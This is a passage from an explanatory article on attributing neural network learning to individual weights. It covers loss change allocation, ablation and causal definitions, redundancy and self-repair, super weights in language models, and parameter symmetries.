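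A weight's large share of an improvement can also be misleading. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) looked for the weights that let Pythia models recite passages from their training data. They simulated a training step on each passage at various points in training and ranked the weights by how much their changes lowered the loss on that passage. The input embeddings, which convert each fragment of text into numbers, dominated the ranking. But setting the top-ranked embedding weights to zero damaged the model's predictions on other text as fast as it removed the memorised passages. They concluded that the embeddings' large shares were an artefact of training rather than a sign that the embeddings caused memorisation.

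After they excluded the embeddings, the same ranking worked well. In the model with a billion weights, zeroing about 0.002% of the weights stopped the recitation of all the sampled passages and changed the loss on other text by less than 0.1. Nobody could have told from the shares alone that they would be a good guide inside the network and a poor one in the embeddings. The shares were also estimates, since the published models do not include the optimiser's running averages.

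One can divide an update by its source as well as by weight. In *A Step Towards Forgetting*, Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026) trained small language models on one classification task and then on a second. During the second, the models became less likely to give any of the answers from the first. The researchers split each Adam update into a part from the current slopes and a part from stored slopes of earlier steps. In all 13 runs analysed this way, the stored slopes on balance pushed the models towards losing the old answers, while the current slopes pushed the other way.

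Ruscio and colleagues then erased the stored slopes at certain steps, holding the size of the first altered update fixed. The immediate effect depended on the run. In one run of a model with 135 million weights, the normal eighth update raised the loss on the old task by 0.080, while the altered update lowered it by 0.036. In another run, the normal update lowered the loss by 0.038, while the altered update lowered it by only 0.012.

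After 32 further steps, the erasure had reduced the loss on the old task in all six series of Adam runs, as the division would suggest. But the altered models had not always made the same progress on the new task as the unaltered ones. For the larger Pythia model, the average advantage was 0.127 after equal numbers of steps. Between versions with the same loss on the new task, the advantage was only 0.026 at one level of that loss and became a slight disadvantage at a lower level. Ruscio and colleagues point out that changing the stored slopes changes the path itself, whereas the division describes the path the model actually took.

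### Totals for layers, periods and directions

LCA may still be useful despite this, because few people want to know the share of a single weight. They want to know which part of a network was learning at what time, and totals over groups of weights may be good enough for that. If w1 and w2 belong to the same group, the group's share is 0.4608 on every path. The total over all weights for a period is the difference between the loss at the start and the loss at the end. A layer's total still depends on the path, however, because it includes part of the layer's interactions with other layers, and the size of that part varies with the path.

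Layer totals have become practical for larger models, mostly through approximation. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics for Neural Machine Translation*, estimated the slopes from one fresh mini-batch per step instead of the full training set, which only doubled the training time. On a sample small enough for the full calculation, the two methods ranked the parts of the network almost identically (rank correlation 0.905). In the part that produces the translation, later layers contributed more than earlier ones. The word embeddings contributed very little, but Zhu and colleagues averaged over the weights in each part, and the many embeddings of rare words, which seldom change, lowered the average. Summing the contributions instead could rank the parts differently.

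Eichin and colleagues applied ExPLAIND to EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion weights, by simulating one update at each of 37 saved checkpoints. Until about step 60,000, most of the reduction in loss came from the layers of ordinary neurons. Later, a larger share came from the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in a text. This describes when different parts of the model were learning, but it does not show that training had to happen in that order.

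They also studied a small network that learned addition with remainders and showed grokking. The layer totals suggested that the middle layers had formed a working procedure before the outer layers adapted to it. Causal evidence for this came from copying two of the trained middle layers into an otherwise random network. That network skipped the usual memorisation phase and learned to solve new problems within the first 200 steps, whereas the original had needed 1,939 steps to solve them all.

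We can also total the improvement by direction, meaning a fixed pattern of change across many weights, such as "w1 and w2 rise by the same amount". In the example where both weights go from 0.2 to 1, the whole movement lies along that direction, so it accounts for the entire 0.4608. The opposite pattern, in which one weight rises as the other falls, accounts for none of it. The split between w1 and w2 was ambiguous only because we described a joint movement one weight at a time.

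*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) turned this idea into a method called POLCA. The method selects directions in which the loss has the sharpest curvature at successive points in training and discards those along which the loss rises overall. For each training example, it multiplies the slope of the example's loss along a direction by the weights' movement in that direction, with a correction for curvature. It then groups examples whose losses fell at similar times along the same direction.

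Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA on a small language model learning to add three-digit numbers. One skill in this task is carrying a 1 to the next digit. They measured how well each method isolated this skill by the proportion of carries in its best group of examples. This was 51 percent when they grouped examples by the undivided loss, 79 percent with LCA for single weights, and 97 percent with POLCA. The POLCA groups also contained far more sudden improvements that the overall loss curve had hidden. In a 40-million-weight model they trained on Wikipedia, 22 of the 26 directions they kept had at least one group with a simple grammatical description.

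The directions were therefore more informative than single weights, at least in small models. Kangaslahti and colleagues consider it an open question which directions are best, and one direction could still mix several concepts. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) uses a related method to study why training settings tuned on small networks also work on larger ones. It adds up estimated loss changes over the whole run but keeps only the few directions with the largest changes in each weight matrix.

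However, a direction's share is no more a causal claim than a weight's share. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) tried to test whether removing a direction from the updates would harm learning as much as the paper's formula predicts. In small arithmetic models, a score based on the slopes alone correlated at about 0.76 with the loss change for each direction. But those loss changes were also estimated from slopes, so the test does not cover how the rest of the network would have adapted.

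Stronger tests restrict the updates during training. The gradient usually lies mostly within a small set of directions where the loss curves steeply, but Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, found that the training loss stopped falling when they allowed the weights to move only in those directions. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) reports that the loss also stalled or even diverged under this restriction when several machines trained copies of a network separately and averaged them from time to time.

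*Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation based on step size. A step that is too large for the steep directions can raise the loss along them while lowering it along the flatter ones.

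## Redundant weights and the but-for test

A weight's share of an improvement does not show what would have happened without that weight. To find out, researchers usually remove the weight, or a larger part of the network, and look for a change in behaviour. They call this ablation, which can mean setting a number to zero or replacing it with a value from elsewhere.

Ablation relies on the but-for test, under which something is a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes this as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury cases. But the test can give the wrong answer in trained networks, because they often contain several parts that can do the same job.

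### Two ways to fail the test

Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, on connections that each carry an input of 1, and it outputs "yes" when a + b is at least 1. After training, both weights are 1.

| a | b | a + b | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

If either weight *a* or weight *b* is removed alone, the answer is still "yes", so by the but-for test neither weight is a cause of it. But removing both changes the answer to "no", and nothing else in the network could have produced the "yes". Philosophers call this overdetermination, which means that several causes act at once and each would have been enough alone.

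The test also fails when one cause keeps another from acting, which philosophers call preemption. Now let a and b be the activations of two neurons, with b = 1 − a, so b is active only when a is not. When a is 1, b is 0 and the answer is "yes". If we remove a, b rises to 1 and the answer is still "yes".

In the standard example of preemption, two children throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's throw is just as accurate and would have shattered the bottle a moment later if Suzy had not thrown. Suzy's throw therefore fails the but-for test, even though her rock clearly broke the bottle.

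### Actual causation and what it costs to check

Halpern and Pearl proposed a definition of "actual cause" that keeps the idea of imagining a change but allows other facts to stay fixed meanwhile. In the version that Halpern (2015) set out in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, a set of values is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The variables really had those values, and the outcome really occurred.
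2. Changing the values would have prevented the outcome, if some other variables had stayed at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the second condition.

The set of "other variables" in the second condition may be empty, and *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) points out that the definition then reduces to the but-for test.

This solves the case of the backup neuron. We hold b at 0, its actual value, and remove a. The answer becomes "no", so a was a cause. For the bottle, we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit it. That requires a model with a separate variable for the hit, and *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) gives the equation: Billy's rock hits if Billy throws and Suzy's rock has not already hit. If the model only recorded who threw, nothing in it would distinguish the two children. Both throws together would also meet the second condition,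 but they fail the third because Suzy's throw is enough. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) also uses this smallest-set requirement to explain why Billy's throw does not count.

The definition gives a less satisfying answer for the two redundant weights. With b held at 1, the answer stays "yes" whatever a is. Only changing both weights prevents it, so the pair is the cause and a is only part of a cause. Halpern and Pearl's original definition was more permissive. It allowed b to be set to 0, a value it never had, so a counts as a cause by itself. Another approach, which *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) traces to work by Beckers, counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set that is enough for the outcome. On that view, a and b are both causes. The definitions agree about what happens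 under every intervention and differ only in what they call a cause.

Chockler and Halpern also proposed a degree of responsibility. A cause has responsibility 1 / (1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other things one has to change before the cause passes the but-for test. Each of the two weights has a responsibility of 1/2. If any one of a hundred weights were enough on its own, each would have a responsibility of 1/100.

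Like exact Shapley values, all of these definitions require a search through combinations, whose number doubles with each additional part. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and Halpern (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, recall that checking the original definition is NP-complete when every variable has only two values, so no known method stays fast in the worst case as the model grows. The problem is probably harder when variables can take many values, as weights do. *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?* reports the same NP-completeness even for circuits of simple logic gates, which are closely related to the table above. Particular networks may be easier than the worst case, but no general shortcut is known for finding which weights back each other up.

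### Missed causes and ambiguous effects

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that research on neural networks relies on but-for reasoning without allowing for its known failures. A typical experiment runs a language model on "The managers" and stores the activation of one neuron. It then runs the model on "The manager", inserts the stored activation, and measures how far the model's preference shifts from "is" to "are". Researchers repeat this one part at a time and keep the parts with a large effect. They may present these parts and their connections as a circuit, meaning the proposed mechanism of the behaviour.

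Unlike in the "yes" example, effects in networks come in degrees, so a redundant part should have at least a small effect. Mueller argues that a small effect doesn't help much. Suppose two neurons each add 4 to the input of a third, whose activation follows the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that levels off at 1. The third neuron's activation is 0.9997 with both inputs, 0.982 with one, and 0.5 with neither. Removing one neuron lowers the activation by 0.018, while removing both lowers it by 0.5. Researchers usually ignore effects below some threshold, so both neurons would be left out of the explanation.

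The ambiguity arises because dependence does not always carry through a chain of causes. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the survival does not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have survived without it. Similarly, one neuron can strongly affect a second neuron that strongly affects the output, yet have almost no effect on the output because it also triggers something that cancels its influence. Whether the first neuron "matters" then depends on whether one measures its effect on the second neuron or on the output.

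Mueller found an example in Pythia-70M, a small language model. An earlier study had mapped the circuit the model uses to continue numbered lists. The circuit contained a feature (a property of the input that the network represents internally) for "the next item in a sequence", but nothing earlier in the circuit led to it, because the method kept only parts that affected the final answer. Mueller instead searched for parts that affected the feature's own activation, and found a chain from detectors of single numbers, through detectors of number sequences, to detectors of increasing sequences.

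Mueller recommends testing in both directions, by removing active parts and by switching on inactive ones. In the "yes" example, if we start from two zeros and switch on a alone, the answer changes from "no" to "yes", so a passes the test. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) applied this idea to three language tasks. A search in only one direction could not fully recover "OR gates", where either of two inputs is enough. Adding the other direction produced circuits that were more complete and varied less between random seeds.

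Switching on single parts won't find a part that works only together with others, and testing all combinations is impossible in practice, so Mueller suggested searches that add one part at a time to a growing set. Mueller acknowledged that researchers had not yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, since the effects of its parts seem to be mostly additive, but preemption was already well documented.

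### Pruning

The oldest evidence for redundancy comes from pruning, the practice of deleting weights from trained networks, which engineers have used since around 1990 to make networks smaller. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Jaiswal and colleagues that one can remove 30 to 50 percent of a pretrained language model's weights without retraining, but that performance collapses quickly beyond a certain point.

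The effect of deleting weights depends on which ones are deleted. *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) compared pruning methods by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next fragment of text. A perplexity of 17 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely fragments. Deleting the smallest weights gave the worst results. Two newer methods, SparseGPT and Wanda, kept perplexity close to the original in most models. But Falcon 7B did badly with every method, and Wanda raised its perplexity from 19.9 to 85.7.

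Engineers can also remove whole layers. *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024) removed 30 to 50 percent of the layers of language models before retraining them to turn texts into numerical summaries, and found little loss of performance. Without such retraining, performance can suffer after far fewer removals. In *PIP* (2025), removing 12.5 percent of the layers of OPT-1.3B, a model with 1.3 billion weights, raised its perplexity from 16.9 to 20.4, and removing 29 percent raised it to 98.9. The loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, rose about nine times as much in the second case, with 2.3 times as many layers removed.

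We should expect some of that acceleration even without redundancy, because a sensible method removes the least important layers first. But it could also occur because the early deletions used up the network's backups. In the "yes" example, deleting a is harmless only as long as b stays, so weights that are safe to delete individually may not be safe to delete together. Pruning results also do not distinguish weights that do nothing from weights that have a backup. When engineers retrain after pruning, the remaining weights may take on functions they did not have before.

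### Self-repair

Language models also compensate for damage without retraining. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed single attention layers and found that another layer made up for part of what was lost. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a method that encourages redundancy by randomly switching off parts of the network during training.

Other researchers had found something similar in attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer. Some heads take over a task only after an experimenter removes the heads that normally do it. Mueller classes both findings as preemption. Ablation would reveal the main heads but understate their role, because the backups would compensate. It would reveal the backups only after the main heads were gone.

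We can exclude this compensation by holding the later layers at their original activations while removing an earlier part, just as we held b at 0. This measures the part's direct contribution, which is what it did in the intact network. Ordinary ablation is also valid, but it measures how well the network performs without the part.

More recent work suggests that some of this compensation comes from the layers' normal behaviour. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, each layer adds its output to a list of running totals, the residual stream, which the next layer takes as input. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer added. The similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs averaged about −0.2, on a scale from −1 (opposite directions)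 to 1 (same direction). Models learn this during training. In OLMo 7B, it was not visible after 5 percent of training but had begun to appear after 21 percent.

Patrawala and colleagues then scaled one layer's contribution up and down. When they doubled it, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer often added something in the same direction, especially in the early layers. Suppose a layer adds 10 units in some direction and the next layer subtracts 3. If removing the first layer's contribution also stops the subtraction, the total falls by only 7. If the next layer also adds 2 units, the total falls by only 5. In that case, an experimenter who measures only the final total would underestimate the first layer's contribution by half, even though the network has no dedicated backup.

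The correction also depends on direction, with the next layer cancelling a change almost completely along some directions and strengthening it along others. Patrawala and colleagues caution that removing or doubling a whole contribution puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that the compensation might have a different origin from the everyday corrections.

### Single weights that a model cannot do without

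With so much redundancy, one might expect that no single weight among billions could matter much. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, showed that this is false. They set one weight in Llama-7B to zero and the model produced gibberish. For comparison, they kept that weight and deleted the 7,000 other largest ones:

| Llama-7B | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy on seven tasks |
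|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5.67 | 70.1% |
| Without the one weight | 1,211 | 35.1% |
| Without 7,000 other large weights | 6.08 | 69.2% |

Yu and colleagues called such weights super weights and found between one and six in each model they listed. All of them belong to a down-projection, the matrix through which a layer of ordinary neurons writes its results into the residual stream, and most are in early layers. The researchers found them by running a single prompt through the model and looking for a huge spike in both the input and the output of a down-projection. The positions of the input and output spikes give the weight's column and row, respectively.

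Part of the mechanism is known. The super weight multiplies an already large activation and produces an enormous one, which stays in the residual stream through all later layers. Without the weight, this activation shrinks by 75 percent and the model puts far too much probability on very common words. For the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81 percent. With the weight removed, the most likely next word was "the", at 9 percent.

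The enormous activation cannot account for all of the damage, though. When Yu and colleagues deleted the weight but restored the activation by hand, they recovered only about 42 percent of the lost average accuracy, and perplexity was still 721. Even the 42 percent may be too high, because two of the seven scores used to calculate it match the intact model's to two decimal places, which is odd for a model this damaged.

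*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) describes the neuron that feeds what is probably one of these weights. Neuron 7890 responds very strongly to the first token in the input and hardly at all to later ones, and it passes its signal almost exclusively into a few positions of the residual stream, such as 2533. Yu and colleagues list a super weight for Llama-2-7B at exactly this pair of coordinates. So a single weight's job can be described fairly clearly, in this case as "mark the first token with a very large number". But the description refers to the neuron that detects the first token, which depends on thousands of other weights, and to the later layers that use the mark.

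Not every model depends on its massive activations. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) set these activations to zero in a range of models. Some, including Llama-2-7B, became much worse, while others, such as Falcon-2-11B, hardly changed. The study found no clear indicator of which models would get worse.

### Important weights can be the wrong ones to train

In July 2026, Subramanian and colleagues repeated the deletion experiment on ten models. Five collapsed when the researchers zeroed the weights found by Yu's method. In OLMo-1B, two deletions raised perplexity from 13 to about 48,000. In the other five, which included two Llama 3.2 models and Gemma-2-9B, deleting two weights had almost no effect on perplexity or accuracy.

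Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the damage does not occur in all language models, but the comparison is not quite fair because they chose the weights in the five unaffected models by size instead of looking for activation spikes. Yu and colleagues had already shown that size is a poor guide, since Llama-7B's super weight is not its largest weight and the model can lose thousands of other large ones. The five models may therefore have no super weights, or have them elsewhere. The experiment does show that a very large weight can be dispensable.

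In their other experiment, they tested whether training only a model's most important weights would improve it. They trained selected weights of OLMo-1B on a set of four-choice science questions and froze the rest. Guessing would get 25 percent of the answers right.

| What they trained in OLMo-1B | Number of trained values | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60.7% |
| Top-ranked "super weights" | 100 | 25.3% |
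| Top-ranked "super weights" | 4,096 | 26.3% |
| The top 4,096 and their neighbours in the matrix | about 36,900 | 25.6% |
| Random weights in the same down-projections | 4,096 | 64.2% |
| Low-rank update to the down-projections | 1.3 million | 68.8% |

The low-rank update in the last row is LoRA, a common way to adapt a model with few resources. It changes every weight in a matrix, but only through a small number of patterns that training adjusts. Training the top-ranked weights also lowered the larger OLMo-7B's accuracy from 73 percent to the level of guessing, even though the loss on the training questions, which gradient descent is meant to reduce, fell throughout.

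The striking contrast with random weights comes from a single random seed on one model. It is also unclear which weights Subramanian and colleagues trained, because they describe the selection as a ranking by size in one place and as based on activation spikes in another. Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for OLMo-1B, so most of the 100 to 8,192 weights in these runs must have been other weights, probably just very large ones.

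Subramanian and colleagues suggest that the cause is a feedback loop in which a large weight produces a large activation, which produces a large slope and then a large update. This doesn't fit well with their optimiser, a version of Adam, which largely cancels differences in the size of slopes. A simpler possibility is that an update of ordinary size does more damage at these positions. Raising a weight by 0.01 adds 10 to the sum if it receives an activation of 1,000, but only 0.01 if it receives an activation of 1. The experiments used the same learning rate throughout, so a lower one might have done less harm.

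The damage from removing a weight is a poor guide to the benefit of changing it. This was also true of Rumelhart's small symmetry detector, where training only one weight of a balanced pair would have upset the balance.

### Four neurons that cover for one another

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for the smallest set of neurons whose loss would severely damage a model. They added random noise to the input, ranked neurons by how much their activations changed, and set them to zero in order from the top until perplexity rose at least tenfold. In 21 models this took between 3 and 45 neurons. In Qwen2.5-72B, which has 72 billion weights, zeroing three neurons raised perplexity from 10 to about 22,000, and the model then scored zero on all seven benchmarks they tried.

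Subramanian and colleagues saw no effect from deleting the two largest weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, but the search found 11 neurons in the same model, and zeroing them raised its perplexity from 12 to about 400. Each neuron's activation depends on many weights, however, so these results are about groups of weights.

For two of the smaller models, Qin and colleagues tested every combination of the four critical neurons:

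| Neurons set to zero | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 | 13.4 to 13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 | 13.9 to 14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 | 15.4 to 30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

This case repeats the "yes" example in a working language model. Someone who removed one neuron at a time would conclude that none of the four matters, and even removing pairs would look harmless. The results look more like redundancy than the tightly coupled circuit Qin and colleagues describe, in which each neuron depends on the others. If each neuron needed the other three, removing any one should break the circuit, yet the model works almost normally with only one of the four left.

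They may also be the missing example of simultaneous overdetermination that Mueller described in 2024. Confirming this would require checking whether all four neurons perform the function in the intact model or some take over only when others fail, since the perplexities are compatible with both.

### Removing a weight is not undoing its change

Ablation measures the effect of a weight's final value, which can differ from the effect of a change in that weight. In the two-weight network with input and target both 1, suppose the last stretch of training moved w1 from 0.9 to 1 while w2 stayed at 1. Setting w1 to zero raises the loss from 0 to 0.5, but returning it to 0.9 raises the loss by only 0.005, a hundredth as much. A weight that starts at a good value and never moves can be essential to the network even though there is no change to explain. Testing the effect of a change requires restoring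 the weight's earlier value, and that test is subject to all the same problems of redundancy and compensation.

The damage from removing a weight also doesn't reveal why training gave that weight its role. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) studied the enormous activations that super weights help to create. It compared the three residual stream positions with the largest activations across three training runs of Pythia-410M, each with a different random seed. No position appeared in the top three of more than one run, and within a run the top three had settled by about step 4,000 of 143,000. The model reliably develops a few enormous activations, but their positions depend on the random seed.

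The carriers can also compensate for one another. Many attention heads attend to the first token when nothing else is relevant. At step 16,000, removing one of the three largest activations reduced this attention by at most 0.015, while removing all three reduced it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects. In a model with 51 million weights, the largest activation grew back after McClendon and colleagues zeroed the weights that produce it and resumed training.

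McClendon and colleagues could explain the size of these activations much better than their location. When they switched off weight decay near the peak, the overall scale of the activations kept rising, whereas with decay it fell. In runs with different amounts of decay, the peak of the largest activation was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the decay, so four times as much decay would halve it. Single weights rarely allow this kind of causal explanation. But they found no measurement that predicted which of the large activations would survive to the end of training.

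## Different weights that compute the same function

The large activations of Pythia-410M appear at different positions in different training runs, and nothing in the data makes one position better than another. Swapping two positions in the residual stream, and making the same swap in all the weights that read from or write to it, leaves the model's output unchanged for every text. The many possible rearrangements of this kind limit what the value of a single weight can mean, even in a network without redundant components.

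A parameter symmetry is a transformation of the weights that leaves the network's input-output function exactly the same. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, state the condition as

f(g · θ, x) = f(θ, x)

where f is the network, θ stands for all its weights, x is the input and g · θ stands for the weights after the transformation g. The equation must hold for every input and every setting of the weights, and one must be able to undo the transformation. This excludes changes that happen to be harmless on one dataset or in one trained network.

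### Reordering, rescaling and mixing

The simplest symmetry is reordering the neurons in a hidden layer. Suppose one neuron has an incoming weight of 3 and an outgoing weight of 2, and its neighbour has −1 and 5. If the two swap positions along with their weights, the next layer adds up the same contributions in a different order. A layer of n neurons has n! possible orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), which is 3,628,800 for ten neurons and a number with 1,167 digits for 512. Each layer can be reordered independently, so the total number of arrangements is the product of the counts for each layer.

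The usual random starting weights favour no particular order of neurons, and gradient descent treats all orders alike. Independent training runs therefore arrive at different orders, as Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*. Neuron 17 in one run is no more likely to match neuron 17 in another run than to match neuron 300.

Rescaling applies to rectified linear units (ReLUs), which are neurons that replace negative sums with zero. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. The network therefore computes the same function if all the neuron's incoming weights are multiplied by 10 and all its outgoing weights are divided by 10, so that a pair like 0.5 and 2 becomes 5 and 0.2. Any positive factor works, so each neuron has infinitely many equivalent settings. Some networks also use batch normalisation, which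 brings each neuron's sums to a standard spread across the mini-batch. In those networks, doubling all of a neuron's incoming weights has no effect even if the outgoing weights stay the same.

The third kind of symmetry occurs where two weight matrices follow each other without a non-linear function between them. One can insert any invertible matrix A together with its inverse:

W2 × W1 = (W2 × A⁻¹) × (A × W1)

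The two brackets are new weight matrices with the same product as the originals. Because A can mix neurons, this family of equivalent weights is much larger than the one produced by reordering and rescaling. Mixing is also why the strong pattern in the earlier linear network could occupy one hidden neuron or spread over two.

The attention heads of a language model contain linear pairs, although the model as a whole is nonlinear. In each pair, one matrix extracts information from a position in the text and the next writes it to the residual stream, so only their product affects the output. Pythia-410M has 24 layers with 16 heads each, and each head passes 64 numbers from the first matrix to the second, so A has 64 × 64 entries per head. Across all heads, these weights can change in about 1.6 million independent directions without changing the model's output.

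### One function, two different steps

In the two-weight network, the matrix A is a single number. Multiplying w1 by 2 and dividing w2 by 2 turns the setting (1, 1) into (2, 0.5), and both settings multiply the input by 1. With an input of 1 and a target of 1.5, both give an output of 1 and an error of 0.5. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 then separates them:

| Start (w1, w2) | Change in w1 | Change in w2 | New weights | New output |
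|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +0.05 | +0.05 | (1.05, 1.05) | 1.1025 |
| (2, 0.5) | +0.025 | +0.1 | (2.025, 0.6) | 1.215 |

Each weight's gradient has the other weight as a factor, so the smaller weight gets the larger update. Zhao and colleagues describe the general case, in which weight settings related by a symmetry have the same loss but can have different gradients and training paths.

The size of a weight is a poor guide to its importance here. In the setting (2, 0.5), w1 is four times as large as w2, but the network needs both. The size of a weight's change is no better a guide, since both weights move equally far in one network, while w2 moves four times as far as w1 in the other. Loss change allocation would split the fall in loss equally in the first network and about 15 to 1 in favour of w2 in the second. Both networks computed the same function before the step and trained on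 the same example, so the ratios differ only because the networks use different pairs of weights whose product is 1.

Still, the weights' values are only partly arbitrary, because the way the factor was divided affected learning. The second network removed 43 percent of its error in one step, while the first removed only about 20 percent. To explain why w2 rose by 0.1, one has to mention that w1 was 2, and then explain why w1 was 2.

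The answer to that is often the random starting weights, which set the value of w1² − w2². Training with very small steps leaves this value unchanged. Zhao and colleagues explain that such constants arise from symmetries, much as conservation laws do in physics. Here the value is 0 for the first network and 3.75 for the second. If training continues with very small steps until the output is 1.5, the first network ends near (1.22, 1.22) and the second near (2.07, 0.73). The two networks then compute the same function again, but w1 has risen by 0.22 in the first and by 0.07 in the second.

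A weight can also change a lot while the function barely changes. Suppose the target is 1, so that (2, 0.5) is already correct, and training includes a little weight decay. Weight decay pushes the weights towards a smaller sum of squares, which is 4.25 for (2, 0.5) and 2 for (1, 1). The weight w1 gradually falls from 2 to about 1 and w2 rises from 0.5 to about 1, while the output stays close to 1. One weight has halved and the other has doubled, although the network has learned nothing new about the data.

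### Freedom near one solution or on one dataset

Some weight changes preserve the network's function only when other weights have particular values. If two neurons have identical incoming weights, and outgoing weights of 3 and 4, only the sum of the outgoing weights affects the output, so changing them to 1 and 6 leaves the function the same. This freedom disappears if the incoming weights differ, so it is a property of that particular solution rather than the architecture.

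The training data can also leave individual weights undetermined. If two input features are equal in every training example, the training loss depends only on the sum of their weights, but the separate values matter on a new example where the features differ. Researchers call all such freedom in the weights degeneracy. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) applies the idea to single inputs by looking for directions in the weights that can be removed without harm on some inputs but are needed on others.

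*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) argues that degeneracy obscures the features a network computes when we study its weights and activations. Workarounds exist for degeneracy that comes from the architecture, as in attention heads. But singular learning theory, a statistical theory of models with degenerate solutions, suggests that trained networks that generalise well will have more degeneracy.

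The theory measures degeneracy by volume. Start from a solution and consider all nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly as

volume ≈ c × ε^λ

where c is a constant and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced as a measure of a network's complexity. (The full formula can also include a logarithmic factor.) With d weights and no degeneracy, λ is d/2, and degeneracy makes it smaller. In the two-weight network, all the settings with w1 × w2 = 1.5 are perfect, so the loss rises in only one direction and λ is 1/2 instead of 1. Allowing a hundredth of the error therefore leaves a tenth of the area, where it would leave only a hundredth if both directions mattered.

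Nobody can measure this volume directly in a large network. Researchers instead estimate λ by sampling weight settings around the solution and measuring how far the loss rises on average, as *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) describes. A small rise indicates a lot of freedom. Hitchcock and Hoogland tested five sampling methods on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million weights, for which exact values of λ are available. The methods recovered useful information about the surroundings of a solution, although no theory yet guarantees that they should. But λ is one number for a whole neighbourhood, so it doesn't identify which weights are free to move.

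### Can one get rid of the coordinates?

A convention can remove much of the freedom. For example, it could require each ReLU neuron's incoming weight vector to have length 1 and then sort the neurons. Most weights would then have a single value, but a different convention would give different values. The alternative is to use only quantities that no symmetry can change, such as the product w1 × w2. This avoids the dependence on a convention, but the explanation is then about a combination of weights rather than a single weight.

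Some optimisers are less sensitive to the choice of coordinates. In the two-weight network, Path-SGD divides the slope for each weight by the square of the other weight. One step then takes (1, 1) to (1.05, 1.05) and (2, 0.5) to (2.1, 0.525), and the output is 1.1025 in both cases. Every weight grows by 5 percent, so under this optimiser the percentage change doesn't depend on which pair of weights the network started with, although the raw change does. Natural gradient descent, which measures a step by its effect on the model's predictions, handles symmetries more generally, but it is exact only for infinitely small steps. Adam only partly reduces the sensitivity. Its first step would move every weight by 0.1, giving an output of 1.21 from (1, 1) and 1.26 from (2, 0.5).

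Real architectures also single out some coordinates. A non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, so mixing neurons with an arbitrary matrix would change what the network computes. According to proofs surveyed by Zhao and colleagues, for several classes of ReLU networks, reordering and rescaling neurons are the only symmetries at many weight settings, though others become more likely with depth. Those two operations preserve the sign of each weight and, in the first layer, the ratio between any two weights that enter the same neuron. In Rumelhart's symmetry detector, for instance, the weights from the first and last inputs are equal and opposite, and they would remain so under any reordering because this is a relation between two weights.

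Engineers can also break symmetries deliberately, for example by fixing some of each neuron's weights at random constants so that no two neurons are interchangeable. Bürgin and colleagues show why this can fail in practice. If a neuron receives no input from one pixel of an image, that pixel's brightness may still be predictable from neighbouring pixels. The neuron can then compute the same output as one connected to every pixel, so the symmetry remains on the images the network actually receives. However, the two neurons may need weights of very different sizes to do this, and training tends to produce small weights. If the difference is large enough, the same neurons learn the same features in every run. The degree to which the symmetry is broken therefore depends on the data as well as the design.

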